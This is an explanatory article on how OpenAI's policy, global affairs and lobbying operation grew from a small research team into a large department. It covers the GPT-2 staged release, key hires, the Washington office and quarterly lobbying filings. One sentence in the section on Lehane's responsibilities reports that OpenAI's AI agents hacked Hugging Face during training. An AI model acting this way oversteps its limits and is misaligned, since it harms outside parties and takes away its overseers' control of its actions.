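# OpenAI's policy, global affairs and lobbying staff: its growth and its effect on the company's positions

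## OpenAI's first policy staff and what they did

OpenAI is the San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. A group of wealthy technology entrepreneurs, including Elon Musk, launched it in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public*. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a person, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI has employed policy staff for most of its history. At first, a few people wrote papers, advised colleagues and explained the technology to officials. By late 2026, the company had a worldwide department led by political professionals, and it and its critics disagree about whether the new staff changed what it says about regulation and safety.

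Policy work at an AI company takes several forms. Policy research is the study of AI's effects and possible rules, and it leads to publications or advice to the company's executives. Public policy work involves briefing officials, answering their questions and arguing for the company's view of a bill. Registered lobbying is the part of this work that US law requires an organisation to report. According to *AI Lobby Expands*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, organisations must file a form every quarter if they discuss specific laws and regulations with decision makers or their staffs. A researcher who publishes a paper on the misuse of language models is therefore not lobbying, but a colleague who takes the paper to a senator's office and asks for a change to a bill is doing the kind of work the disclosure law covers.

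Four more terms often come up in disputes over AI law. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-2, which could write a few coherent paragraphs, was a frontier model in early 2019. Five years later, *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) put the cost of training a model of that class from scratch at around $20. Under a licensing regime, a developer needs a government permit to build or release a powerful model, just as a drug company needs approval to sell a new medicine. Preemption is federal law overriding state law on the same subject. If Congress set a national safety rule for frontier models and barred states from adding their own, California could no longer enforce SB 53, its law on the safety duties of frontier developers.

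Leading the Future is a super PAC that launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and others. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Lapowsky reports in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* that Leading the Future ran attack ads against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

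### Clark's team

Jack Clark led the early policy work. In April 2018 he was strategy and communications director, and the biography he submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) for a hearing listed AI policy and strategy as his focus. By February 2019 he was policy director.

Clark's testimony at that hearing is a good record of what OpenAI wanted from government when it was small. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) asked a House subcommittee for more dialogue between officials and researchers about ethical norms, more funded PhD places, more retraining for workers, and a serious public effort to measure AI progress. He suggested that NIST, the federal standards agency, lead the measurement, and wondered whether Congress should revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which had stopped work in 1995. None of this would have bound OpenAI to anything. Clark thought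 that agreed norms could later become templates for law, and that early work on them would spare the country "reactive regulation". The first policy staff worried openly about the dangers of AI, but in 2018 they were not asking Congress for rules with penalties, and any claim that later staff turned OpenAI away from regulation has to account for that.

Two months before the hearing, OpenAI and a wide set of outside contributors had published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals or hostile groups might repurpose existing AI. Clark gave the subcommittee examples from the report, including more convincing hacking attacks and cleaning robots converted to carry bombs. He argued that the usual control regimes do not seem to fit software that spreads easily and runs on ordinary computers. Developers would therefore have to restrain themselves and consider carefully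 before releasing anything that others could use for harm with little effort.

The report's first-named author was Miles Brundage, who came to OpenAI in 2018 from a postdoctoral post at Oxford and joined the policy team as a research scientist. Amanda Askell worked alongside him. In a February 2019 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, Clark credited these two with the fundamental ideas and called himself a translator who spent perhaps half his time explaining technical trends to policymakers. He contrasted this with what he called the traditional playbook, in which a company hires a lobbyist or ex-politician who speaks policy, and that person consults someone at headquarters who speaks tech. He thought this left both less well informed than they could be. OpenAI would later make roughly this sort of hire, but at the start the same small group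 did both research and public policy work.

### The staged release of GPT-2

The interview took place on 14 February 2019, the day of the team's best-known decision. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published that day, announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI declined to release the full model because it feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published a much smaller version and also withheld the training code and the dataset. The lab called this an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and conceded that some researchers could reproduce the work anyway. It hoped to give AI researchers time to discuss what to publish and when. It also repeated Clark's request of the year before that governments monitor the spread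 of such systems and measure their progress.

Labs had withheld models before. Brundage told 80,000 Hours that the new part was publicly giving misuse as the reason, in the hope that other labs would adopt the practice. Clark compared the announcement to a lawn-mower company starting its publicity by saying that its mower sometimes leaks oil.

In May OpenAI replaced its refusal with a plan for "staged release", which it defined as the gradual release of a family of models, with time after each stage for people to study the effects. It also began sharing the larger versions privately with outside researchers. The full sequence took nine months.

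| 2019 | Largest public version | OpenAI's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Fear of deceptive or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | Much lower misuse risk than the full model; many others could already train an equivalent |
| August | 774 million | Early research with partners; contact with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Text only slightly more credible than the previous version's; no strong evidence of misuse |

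The pauses produced some evidence. Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for genuine *New York Times* articles, though a person had picked the better samples, as a propagandist would. In their later survey, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the 774-million-parameter version scored 6.72. The small gap made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on four extremist ideologies, and it produced usable propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% or better.

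It is harder to say whether the caution was worth it. "No strong evidence of misuse" is equally consistent with the delay having helped and with GPT-2 never having been much of a threat. There is no comparison case to show which is right, and OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of all threats. In February, EFF, the digital rights group, had left open whether withholding the model was correct, but objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without backing them up. In August, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) collected other views. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated an open-source GPT-2, argued that withholding the model hindered work on countermeasures more than it hindered copying. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the work was too easy to replicate for the delay to do much, but saw some value in the precedent.

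Some organizations followed the precedent. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided against releasing its large GPT-2 model, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of their system, Grover. Others did not follow it, and by August Nvidia's researchers had trained a model five times the size of GPT-2. When Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the model's weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

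The policy staff clearly had a large part in the decision. Clark and Brundage were two of the seven people credited on the February post, Brundage is listed first on the May update, and the policy team wrote *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the long report on the release. But the lab's research leaders, Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, were also credited on the February post, which suggests that the policy team did not have to win them over. The case shows that policy staff could help settle what OpenAI released and when, but it is weaker evidence of what would have happened if the researchers had objected.

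OpenAI has since changed its account of the episode. In a 2025 post on safety and alignment, it said it had treated GPT-2 with outsized caution because it believed AGI would arrive in one sudden leap. Brundage, who had left by then, replied that none of the reasoning rested on that belief, and that the incremental release foreshadowed the company's current practice of deploying models and learning from their use. He feared that the new account sets up a burden of proof under which OpenAI keeps releasing models unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

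Brundage's 2019 interview with 80,000 Hours supports his account of the motive. On the day of the announcement, he said the evidence increasingly pointed to "a more sort of gradual world". His description of the release as incremental throughout is less well supported. In its February post, OpenAI promised further public discussion in six months but did not promise to release any more models, and the stages came in May.

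### The departures and Makanju's arrival

The team soon broke up. On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues for a project that would probably focus more on research and less on products. In 2021 Amodei founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals, with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reports that he wanted to build a more trusted model. A discussion thread from the time, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, used social media and LinkedIn to identify others who left, including Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Ben Mann and Chris Olah, who had led research into the inner workings of models. Pasricha's *Anthropic* counts seven co-founders, all of whom left OpenAI in 2020.

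The policy team lost Clark, as well as Askell and Danny Hernandez, who had both co-written the May 2019 update on GPT-2.

Brundage stayed and became head of policy research, and the research side recovered. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he credits his teams with starting the company's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before release. He says they also drove the first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and the tests run on it, and published on the regulation of frontier AI and the governance of computing power. This is his assessment of his own teams, though the work he lists is concrete. In August 2022 the OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton estimated in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* that the company had about 15 policy researchers, 30 people working on alignment (getting models to do what people intend) and 100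 making models more capable. One group within policy research advised the leadership on avoiding existential risk. Hilton warned in March 2026 that many of the post's claims about OpenAI no longer hold, so the figures apply only to 2022.

OpenAI gave the job of dealing with governments to Anna Makanju, a lawyer who had spent eight years in the Obama administration, according to the Obama Foundation's *Anna Makanju*. She worked on European and NATO policy at the Pentagon, served as Russia director at the National Security Council, and advised Vice President Joe Biden on Europe and Eurasia. After 2017 she moved to SpaceX and then, in 2018, to Facebook, now Meta. Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Anna Makanju* lists her titles there, which covered global elections and content regulation. She joined OpenAI as head of public policy three years after she joined Facebook, according to Stanford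 Law School's *Anna Makanju*. She later became vice president of global affairs, the department that handles government relations and public policy.

By 2021 OpenAI had already put Makanju, a former White House official who came from a large technology company, in charge of its relations with governments. Her appointment complicates a common version of this history, in which idealistic researchers ran policy at OpenAI until political operatives displaced them in 2024. By most accounts, her manner set this period apart. A former Biden administration official told Lapowsky that Makanju was "a straight shooter" who cared about AI safety, and a former Obama official said she was trying to have OpenAI seen as a constructive player.

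The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made that job much bigger. Makanju was largely responsible for what Lapowsky calls an educational road show for policymakers, with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as the main presenter. Altman demonstrated ChatGPT to more than 20 lawmakers over breakfast at the Capitol. By June 2023 he had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). Some of the demand came from the politicians. Goba's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman set to visit Congress* (2023) describes a briefing in May as part of an effort by House leaders to get their members up to speed. But Altman also used private meetings with congressional leaders to call for regulation, and that month, with Makanju seated behind him, he proposed a licensing regime to a Senate committee. The New York Times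 called these efforts a "lobbying blitz". Altman was teaching officials about a product and seeking to shape the rules for it in the same meetings, and OpenAI hired its first in-house lobbyist that year.

Very few people worked on the effort. David Robinson, OpenAI's head of policy planning, recalled that senior figures would ask for a conversation and "there was nobody who could pick up the phone". The global affairs team had three people at the start of 2023, according to Computing's *OpenAI expands lobbying team to shape AI regulation*, which relays what the company told the *Financial Times*. That count almost certainly leaves out the policy researchers, since Hilton had counted about 15 of them only months before.

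## From three people to a worldwide department led by political professionals

OpenAI met the demand by hiring. By June 2024 the global affairs team had 35 people, and the company planned to have 50 by the end of that year, according to Computing. The team had become OpenAI's most international unit, with staff in Belgium, Ireland, France, India, Singapore, Brazil, the UK and the US. The next public figure, from the weeks between Donald Trump's election in November 2024 and his return to office, covers only the policy team in Washington. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI expands DC numbers as they expect friendlier reception by Trump administration* put that team at 12 people, three times its earlier size.

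| Date | People | Who is in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 3 | Global affairs, worldwide |
| June 2024 | 35 | Global affairs, worldwide |
| End of 2024 | 50 | Global affairs, worldwide (a target from June, not a result) |
| Around the end of 2024 | 12 | Policy staff in Washington only |

These figures do not form a single trend, because some of the 12 people in Washington were probably among the 35, and it is unclear whether OpenAI reached 50. The Washington figure is about two years old, and no newer headcount seems to be public. For 2025 and 2026, the evidence of growth is the posts and offices that the company added.

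Global affairs grew more than tenfold in about 18 months, while OpenAI as a whole grew a little under threefold in a year. Chris Lehane, who ran policy by then, told Albergotti (2024), in *Sam Altman’s political ‘guru’ on the US election*, that the company had gone from about 700 employees to almost 2,000 in the year to October 2024. Even with 50 people, global affairs would have been under 3% of the company.

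Most of the increase from three to 35 people happened under Makanju. In November 2023 OpenAI hired Chan Park from Microsoft to lead policy and partnerships in the US and Canada. By mid-2024 some people in the industry were complaining that the company was moving from specialists in AI policy to generic tech lobbyists. Makanju told the *Financial Times* that her team had not set out to "quash regulations", because OpenAI's goal was AGI that benefits everyone, not maximum profit. Two months later Lehane had succeeded her as head of policy.

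### Lehane's career before OpenAI

Lehane is a lawyer and Democratic strategist who made his name in Bill Clinton's White House. He and a colleague, Mark Fabiani, handled the scandals that threatened the president, and the pair became known as the "Masters of Disaster". Lapowsky credits Lehane with coining "vast right-wing conspiracy", a phrase for the conservative propaganda surrounding the Clintons. Revolving Door Project's critical profile, *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), describes how the two men responded to Whitewater, an investigation into the Clintons' property dealings. They gave reporters a huge number of documents, hoping that nobody could reduce them to one damaging story.

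After working on Al Gore's 2000 presidential campaign, Lehane set up a consultancy with Fabiani for clients the public had turned against, including the cyclist Lance Armstrong and the Weinstein Company, a film studio. In 2015 he became head of global policy and public affairs at Airbnb, the home-rental company. A San Francisco ballot measure, Proposition F, threatened its business there. Lehane spent heavily on organising Airbnb's hosts and customers, pressured city politicians and offered tax agreements to those who still had doubts. The Revolving Door Project dismisses the agreements as fig leaves.

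He became chief strategy officer of the crypto investment firm Haun Ventures in 2022 and joined an advisory council at the crypto exchange Coinbase the next year. He also helped set up Fairshake, a super PAC that worked to defeat anti-crypto candidates in the 2024 elections and later became the model for Leading the Future. He joined Coinbase's board in 2024 and was still on it in 2026 while running global affairs at OpenAI. Emilie Choi, Coinbase's chief operating officer, told Lapowsky that crypto had been close to extinction in the US until Lehane helped the industry change Washington's stance.

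### From consultant to chief global affairs officer

Lehane says he was never one of Altman's old friends. He got to know Altman a little when Altman was at Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Airbnb. Lehane gave talks at Y Combinator urging founders to think early about policy and communications. After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, he contacted Altman and told him he was like a long-shot presidential candidate who had just won the nomination. Altman was suddenly famous, but people knew little about him, and he needed ways to show them his values.

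A year later, in November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but he was soon back in charge. The crisis brought him and Lehane closer. Lapowsky reports that Lehane helped Altman through it as a consultant.

Lehane joined OpenAI in April 2024. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Maker Enlists Humans to Win Over Fans in D.C. and Beyond* (2024) reported on 26 April that he had joined that week, which fits Lapowsky's account that he arrived in early 2024 as vice president of public works. The Revolving Door Project dates his official entry to August 2024, but that is when he became vice president of global policy and replaced Makanju. By March 2025 he was chief global affairs officer, the title Axios (2025) gave him in an interview. He may have been promoted somewhat earlier, since the Washington Examiner had called him "head of global affairs" a few months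 before.

In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. The company told Lapowsky that it took this position before Lehane officially had the policy role. That may well be true, but he had been a vice president since April, so he could still have had a say.

A former employee told Lapowsky that OpenAI moved Makanju to a less prominent job against her will. OpenAI declined to comment on personnel. The change of leader is not in doubt, but the claim that she moved unwillingly comes from one anonymous source.

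In his first months, Lehane spoke favorably of the support for regulation he had inherited. In October 2024 he praised Altman for going to Congress unprompted to say that AI needed appropriate regulation, and called it a sign of Altman's character, though this praise did not commit OpenAI to any particular rule. In the same interview he argued that the government should help the US keep its lead and build the energy supply that AI needs.

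### His method of answering opponents

In 2012 Lehane, Fabiani and the film-maker Bill Guttentag published *Masters of Disaster*, a book of ten "commandments" for damage control. The seventh is "Respond with Overwhelming Force". *Knife Fight*, a film Lehane co-wrote that is loosely based on his career, premiered the same year.

Lehane explained this more fully in a talk at Amherst College, which Lapowsky quotes. He said that anyone who faces opposition should show the public who is behind the attacks, what their motives are and how they expect to benefit. In his view, critics should not be able to attack without paying "some type of price", at least in public exposure. His interviewer summed this up as "You fight back and you make it hurt", and Lehane agreed.

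The method attacks the critic's credibility without answering the criticism. This can serve the public when a competitor is secretly funding a campaign against a company, because voters and legislators should know about it. But critics with no hidden backer also lose time and reputation, and others who see this may decide to keep quiet.

A friend and former colleague described Lehane to Lapowsky more sympathetically. The friend said that Lehane takes on a fight only after deciding that it matters to him and fits his values, and that he is ruthless in politics but not towards people personally. According to the friend, Lehane would also rather state an unpopular position openly than tell officials what they want to hear, and he tries to create "good facts" about a company's effect on the world. At OpenAI this has included promoting Stargate, its $500 billion data centre project, as a source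 of jobs and new industry.

Some of OpenAI's staff learned about his history only after he had taken over. In October 2024, *The New Yorker* published a profile of him that included a long account of the crypto industry's campaign. The former employee said the profile stunned colleagues who did not know about his past, and remembered wondering why the company employed him. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, described his aim as "making sure AI’s disruption works to people’s benefit and not at their expense".

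The book came out more than a decade before Lehane joined OpenAI. It is good evidence of what he thinks works, but it cannot show that he ordered any particular tactic at the company. Lapowsky concedes that Lehane's role in specific cases is often hard to know.

### What the department does

Job advertisements are the best guide to the department's daily work. OpenAI's *US Congressional Lead, Global Affairs* describes a job in Washington that involves building relationships with members of the House and Senate and their staff, supporting the company's leaders in meetings and hearings, and helping to shape strategy and policy documents. OpenAI wanted at least eight years of experience, credibility with Republicans in the federal government, and experience with committees such as Commerce or Judiciary. It offered $252,000 to $280,000 a year plus equity.

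In 2019, Clark had described this kind of hire as the traditional playbook. The applicant must follow AI legislation and explain technical ideas clearly, but the requirements include no technical training or research. They do specify a political party, which suggests that OpenAI was filling a particular gap in its contacts.

OpenAI's *US Executive Branch Lead, Global Affairs* meets administration officials, follows executive actions and new regulations, and works with the company's lawyers and researchers on position papers and replies to government inquiries. The lead also builds coalitions with trade associations, think tanks and advocacy groups.

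Separate staff handle state and local policy, and a team called U.S. Policy and Partnerships deals with outside groups. OpenAI's *US External Affairs Associate, Global Affairs* describes this team as running "campaigns" that several departments plan together and "moving from abstract persuasion to local proof". Staff look for examples of AI helping people in a particular place, and for "trusted validators", people whose opinion a community already respects. The associate finds "credible third-party voices" who can support the company's work on federal and state policy.

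According to the advertisement, the associate is also supposed to gather concerns about child safety, job losses, energy costs and copyright, and pass them on to the people who build the products. OpenAI may sincerely want both this feedback and allies for its positions, but a civil rights group that meets the associate should keep in mind that finding those allies is one of the associate's duties.

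The campaign vocabulary fits a wider change in spring 2026. In April, OpenAI hired lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) called the new approach aggressive, global and "styled on political campaigns", and linked it to fights over data centres and energy use. These subjects involve far more people than the safety of frontier models does. A technical briefing for a Senate office will not settle a dispute over a proposed data centre, which can involve voters, county officials and electricity companies.

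OpenAI built other parts of the department through individual appointments. Around the end of 2024 it put Sasha Baker, a former deputy undersecretary at the Defense Department, in charge of national security. For economic policy, it hired Aaron Chatterji as chief economist, an appointment Lehane had pushed for. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, was hired to lead a programme for foreign governments (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push*, 2025). The head of policy for Asia-Pacific was leaving after six months, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s Singapore-based APAC policy head leaving job after 6 months, source says* (2026).

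Lehane's responsibilities have changed several times. When Hannah Wong, the chief communications officer, left in January 2026, he took charge of her team. He had told start-up founders years before that policy, brand and communications belong together, and for most of 2026 he ran all three at OpenAI. The job was hard that year. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* that in July the company's AI agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during training, and that critics accused OpenAI of saying too little about its operations.

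The arrangement was temporary. In the spring, OpenAI offered the communications job to Jill Hazelbaker, a senior executive at Uber, who turned it down. In November she agreed to join in December as chief corporate affairs officer. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’* that the role is new and covers reputation, brand, social media and partnerships as well as communications. She reports to Brockman, not Lehane.

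OpenAI has also put some policy work outside global affairs. In July 2026 Dean Ball, a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, started a team called Strategic Futures. It studies the risks of frontier AI, its effects on jobs, and how AI labs, governments and society should relate to one another. Ball reports to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). The team's subjects are close to those Brundage's policy researchers once covered, though its head comes from the White House rather than a university. In November OpenAI added Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, as an adviser on national security. Lehane leads the largest part of OpenAI's political work, but several other senior people now work on it too.

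### The Washington office

For years OpenAI's Washington staff worked from a WeWork, a shared office space. In July 2025 the company announced plans for a permanent office called "The Workshop". Albergotti (2025), in *OpenAI to open first DC office to push policy goals*, described it as both a policy hub and a showroom, where officials, teachers and charities could learn to use OpenAI's tools and sometimes see new products early. Lehane explained that "our technology is our best advocate, our best educator, our best lobbyist".

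The office opened in 2026 in the Gallup Building, at 901 F Street in Penn Quarter, and was in use by May, when Lehane gave Axios an interview there. It takes up about 14,500 square feet on the fifth floor, according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Turns Penn Quarter Office Into AI Showroom For Power Brokers* (2026), an AI-assisted article that draws on local business coverage. Most of that is meeting rooms, event space and demonstration stations, with only a small area of standing desks, so the office's size is a poor substitute for the missing headcount of Washington staff.

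Altman's product demonstrations in 2023 had worked on the same principle. An official who has used ChatGPT for an hour may understand it better than one who has read a briefing paper, but the company hosted the session and chose the examples.

OpenAI planned to use the office to win government customers as well as to shape regulation, and it named Park, from global affairs, and Joe Larson, from the defence technology company Anduril, to run it. OpenAI's job listings for Washington also include both Global Affairs and OpenAI for Government, its initiative for public-sector users. In his Axios interview, Lehane argued that AI companies and government now depend on each other so much that they might need a new kind of public-private body to manage the relationship. That dependence gives OpenAI a reason to stay on good terms with officials, and officials who rely on its products a reason to treat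 it leniently.

### The senior hires of 2026

Ann O'Leary's appointment as vice president of global policy became public in January 2026. She had been chief of staff to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and had also worked in the White House, in Congress and at San Francisco's City Hall. She came from the law firm Jenner & Block, where she co-chaired a practice for clients in disputes with government. The firm's announcement, *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI* (2026), called the role "newly created". Lehane had held the same title in 2024, so the phrase presumably means that a policy chief now ranks below him.

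O'Leary brings legal skill and, having managed Governor Newsom's staff, knows how a bill reaches his desk and how his office makes decisions. California matters more to OpenAI than any other state because the company has its headquarters there and Newsom had vetoed one AI safety bill and signed another. Lehane was already a friend of the governor.

In September OpenAI added three people to work on state policy, as Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, reported.

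Jessica Schumer covers the Northeast. She was chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and most recently led Amazon's public policy work in New York. Her New York experience is useful to OpenAI because the state has its own frontier safety law, the RAISE Act. She is also the daughter of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate.

Caulder Harvill-Childs covers the Southeast for OpenAI. He is a Republican who worked for Jon Burns, the speaker of Georgia's House of Representatives, and then managed public policy for Meta. OpenAI's best-known state-level fights have been in states run by Democrats, and Harvill-Childs gives the company contacts among Republicans in state government.

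Thomas MacLellan leads policy on how states defend themselves against cyberattacks, so his job covers a subject rather than a region. He has more than 20 years of experience in the field, and his past employers include the security companies Palo Alto Networks, Symantec and FireEye and the National Governors Association. Of the three, he most resembles the specialists on OpenAI's early policy team, although his expertise is in security rather than AI research.

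Their jobs fit the plan Lehane calls reverse federalism, in which large states pass matching laws that become a national standard in practice. The plan requires people who know particular legislatures, and a small Washington team could not have supplied them.

### The revolving door

Critics call this kind of recruitment the revolving door, meaning the movement of people between government and the companies it regulates. They argue that former officials give employers access that ordinary citizens lack, and that serving officials may be lenient with companies that might later hire them. The Revolving Door Project made this complaint about the Schumer appointment within two weeks. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *What OpenAI Having Chuck Schumer’s Daughter as a Lobbyist Tells Us*, called it another case of powerful families, from either party, being deeply intertwined with the corporations people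 are organising against.

Schumer's case is less serious than Ball's or O'Leary's. She covers a group of states rather than the Senate, her service in the Obama administration ended years ago, and she had already done similar work for Amazon. The objection is mostly to her family's position. Ball's case is the most serious, because he joined OpenAI after helping to write the federal government's plan for AI, and OpenAI wants favourable rules on AI. O'Leary's is less serious than Ball's because, although she had worked for the governor whose signature OpenAI's bills need, she came by way of a law firm that had OpenAI as a client.

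OpenAI responds that it works with everyone. Lehane said in 2024 that AI "does transcend those politics", and that any president would need to cooperate with the industry on infrastructure. OpenAI's policy staff do come from both parties. The Washington hires of late 2024 included two former aides to the Republican senator Lindsey Graham, Matt Rimkunas and Meghan Dorn, and two people from the Biden administration's semiconductor programme, Morgan Dwyer and Ben Schwartz. The September 2026 hires again had ties to both parties. Hiring this way is also practical, since Republicans and Democrats are both writing AI bills and a company that knew only one side would misjudge many of them.

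OpenAI's policy staff includes well-connected people from both parties, which is a good reason to doubt that the company is working for one of them. This balance doesn't resolve Gyauch-Lewis's complaint, which applies equally to both parties, and connections on both sides give a company more access than connections on one. The older objection is that lobbyists have displaced people who understand AI. Bourgeois told Lapowsky that OpenAI still values technical input and relies on it when forming policy positions. The hiring record can't confirm that, because it shows who joined the department but not whose advice the company took.

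## What the federal lobbying filings show

Lobbying spending is another measure of how OpenAI's policy operation grew. The company's quarterly federal disclosures list its total spending, the subjects it raised and the names of its lobbyists. These reports are more regular than its headcount figures, but they cover only part of the policy staff's work, and readers can easily count the same money twice.

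### How disclosure works

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a lobbyist narrowly, as someone who contacts officials more than once for a client and spends at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. These officials include members of Congress, their aides, White House staff and senior people in federal agencies. A company that employs a lobbyist has to register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A lobbying firm has to register each client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter. Both thresholds were slightly lower before 2025.

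OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the last three months of 2025, is typical of what these filings disclose. OpenAI made a good-faith estimate of its lobbying expenses, $890,000 to the nearest $10,000. The report lists four lobbyists, the parts of government OpenAI contacted and three broad issue areas, with a few words on the subjects within each. OpenAI did not have to state its position on any subject, which legislators its lobbyists met or how much it spent on each subject.

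A company with its own lobbyists reports its total lobbying expenses, which under the Lobbying Disclosure Act include fees to outside firms. Those firms also file their own reports of the income they receive from each client. A dollar that OpenAI pays a law firm to lobby should therefore appear in both reports, and adding them together would count it twice.

OpenAI reported $1.02 million in lobbying spending for the first quarter of 2026, and the Revolving Door Project lists $330,000 in fees for OpenAI's four outside firms. If OpenAI filled in the form correctly, the $1.02 million already includes those fees, which make up about a third of it, and adding them to get $1.35 million would count them twice. Legis1, a legislative data service, calls the company's own figure "in-house" lobbying, a common label that makes this mistake easy. Ithildin's *OpenAI*, an anonymous online dossier, adds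 three firms' fees to the $5.01 million that OpenAI reported for 2023 to 2025 and gets about $6.95 million, which is probably almost $2 million too high.

Companies can also choose which definition of lobbying to use for their totals. Some use the Act's definition, and others use one from tax law, which includes some state lobbying and appeals to the public. Small differences between two companies' totals may therefore mean little.

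### The first lobbyists and firms

OpenAI's lobbying registration took effect on 3 October 2023, more than four months after Altman testified to the Senate. By then he had also demonstrated ChatGPT to lawmakers and met many of them privately. This was OpenAI's best-known effort to win over Congress, but none of it appears in the company's filings. OpenAI did not necessarily break any rule, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act does not count testimony to a congressional committee as a lobbying contact, and it does not treat an executive who spends less than a fifth of his time on lobbying as a lobbyist.

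Chan Park was at first OpenAI's only in-house lobbyist, working alongside two large law firms. DLA Piper began lobbying for the company in October, according to Bloomberg Law, and its team included Tony Samp, a former adviser to the Democratic senator Martin Heinrich. Akin Gump's *Lobbying Registration* (2023) took effect on 21 November, four days after the board fired Altman and just before he returned, so OpenAI and the firm had probably agreed on the work before the firing.

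Akin Gump assigned four people with contacts in both parties to lobby for OpenAI. Reginald Babin had been chief counsel to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, until 2022. OpenAI hired Schumer's daughter nearly three years after Babin began lobbying for it. Ed Pagano had been President Obama's liaison to the Senate, and Casey Higgins had advised Paul Ryan, the former Republican speaker of the House. The fourth, Hans Rickhoff, listed no government post.

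OpenAI later hired more lobbying firms. Hogan Lovells' *Lobbying Registration* (2024) named one lobbyist, the former Republican senator Norm Coleman. Miller Strategies' *Lobbying Registration* (2024) took effect on 11 November 2024, six days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. One of the firm's two lobbyists for OpenAI, Jonathan Hiler, had run legislative affairs for Vice President Mike Pence.

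| Firm | Start of work for OpenAI | Fees, 2023 to 2025 | Fees, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLA Piper | October 2023 | $590,000 | $50,000 |
| Akin Gump | November 2023 | $640,000 | $80,000 |
| Hogan Lovells | January 2024 | $20,000 | None listed |
| Miller Strategies | November 2024 | $680,000 | $150,000 |
| Mercury Public Affairs | By late 2025 | $120,000 | $50,000 |

Miller Strategies started working for OpenAI a year after DLA Piper and Akin Gump, but by the end of 2025 OpenAI had paid it more than it had paid either of them. In early 2026 its fee was three times DLA Piper's. Once Republicans held the White House, OpenAI kept its Democratic contacts but spent the most on Republican ones. This fits Lehane's remark that AI transcends party politics, and it also makes ordinary commercial sense.

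The machine-generated index Congress.wiki shows that Mercury files under the client name "Open AI", with a space, so a search for "OpenAI" can miss its filings. Mercury's lobbyists include Cheri Bustos, a former Democratic congresswoman from Illinois.

Park, DLA Piper, Akin Gump and Hogan Lovells were all lobbying for OpenAI before Lehane joined in April 2024, so the company began using professional lobbyists under Makanju.

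### Spending by quarter

The table gives OpenAI's own reported expenses, without adding the firms' income. Ithildin collects the quarterly figures through 2025, which match press reports from the time apart from later corrections. For example, Axios (2024) reported $460,000 for the second quarter of 2024, which OpenAI later amended to $480,000.

| Year | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Total |
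|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Not registered | Not registered | Not registered | $260,000 | $260,000 |
| 2024 | $340,000 | $480,000 | $430,000 | $510,000 | $1.76 million |
| 2025 | $560,000 | $620,000 | $920,000 | $890,000 | $2.99 million |
| 2026 | $1.02 million | $1.2 million | – | – | $2.22 million (first half) |

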